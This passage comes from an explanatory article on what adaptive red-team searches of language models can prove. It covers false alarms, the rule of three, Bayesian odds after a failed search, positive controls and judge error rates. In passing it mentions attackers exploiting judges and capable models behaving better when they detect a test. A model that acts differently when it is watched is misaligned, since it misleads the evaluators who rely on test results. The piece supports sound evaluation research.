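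A tester can also run the whole search on clean targets, meaning models that should not have the failure. This measures how often the attacker and judge together produce false alarms, including those caused by the attacker exploiting the judge. Suppose the search raises an alarm on 62% of clean targets and 95% of flawed ones. If the tester starts out thinking a new target has a 50% chance of being flawed, an alarm raises that to only about 60%. It is hard to find a target that is certainly clean. Behaviours that developers have to plant, like those in Rosu and Wang's experiments, are easier to test this way than general harmfulness.

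### What a failed search shows

If n independent tries produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper limit, so if 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate for prompts of that kind is probably at most about 0.6%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against applying the rule to the messages of an adaptive search. Each message depends on the earlier ones, so a search of 520 messages counts as a single trial.

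The value of that trial depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the search reports a failure when the target has the weakness, and q₀ the chance that it reports one when the target is acceptable. After a search that finds nothing,

new odds of a weakness = old odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

The table starts from a 50% chance that a weakness exists. The first two pairs of values are Kaur's illustrations, and the third represents a poor search.

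| q₁ | q₀ | Chance of a weakness after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 46% |

A search that often succeeds against flawed models can therefore provide almost no evidence of safety if it also succeeds against acceptable ones. To estimate q₁, a tester can run the search on a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. The estimate may still be too high, because a planted weakness can be easier to find than a natural one, and a capable model may behave better when it detects a test.

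Kaur recommends repeating the search from the start with a different operator or random seed. In theory, two failed searches of the first kind would reduce the chance of a weakness to about 1%, but two runs of the same program share its blind spots, so the second adds less than the formula predicts. Using different attacker models is probably better. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they used three times as many battles.

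A count of zero successes can also result from how failure is defined. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the main check counted no successes in 45 battles, while a broader check of the whole output counted 24. In some of those 24, the target was repeating text that the attacker had supplied, so the broader count is not necessarily more accurate. Jain and colleagues rightly decline to treat their zeros as proof of security.

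### Success rates and ordinary use

An adaptive search looks for messages that make the target fail, so its success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. If only one user in ten million would send the message that triggers a failure, a good search may still find it every time. Lee and colleagues dealt with this in their aircraft tests by rewarding likely paths, but most attackers of language models get no such reward.

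Conversely, a model that resists every attack on a list of dangerous requests may still give bad advice to a distressed user who is not attacking it. Kaur compared two standard lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the requests resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the real messages. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, so the lists could still resemble what real attackers send.

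Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming can serve as an existence proof. One confirmed failure shows that the failure is possible, and a developer may want to fix it however rare it is. Estimating its frequency requires a random sample of real conversations, and even then the judge's errors matter. If 0.1% of conversations contain the failure, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 1.1% of all conversations. Roughly eleven in twelve of those flags will be false alarms.
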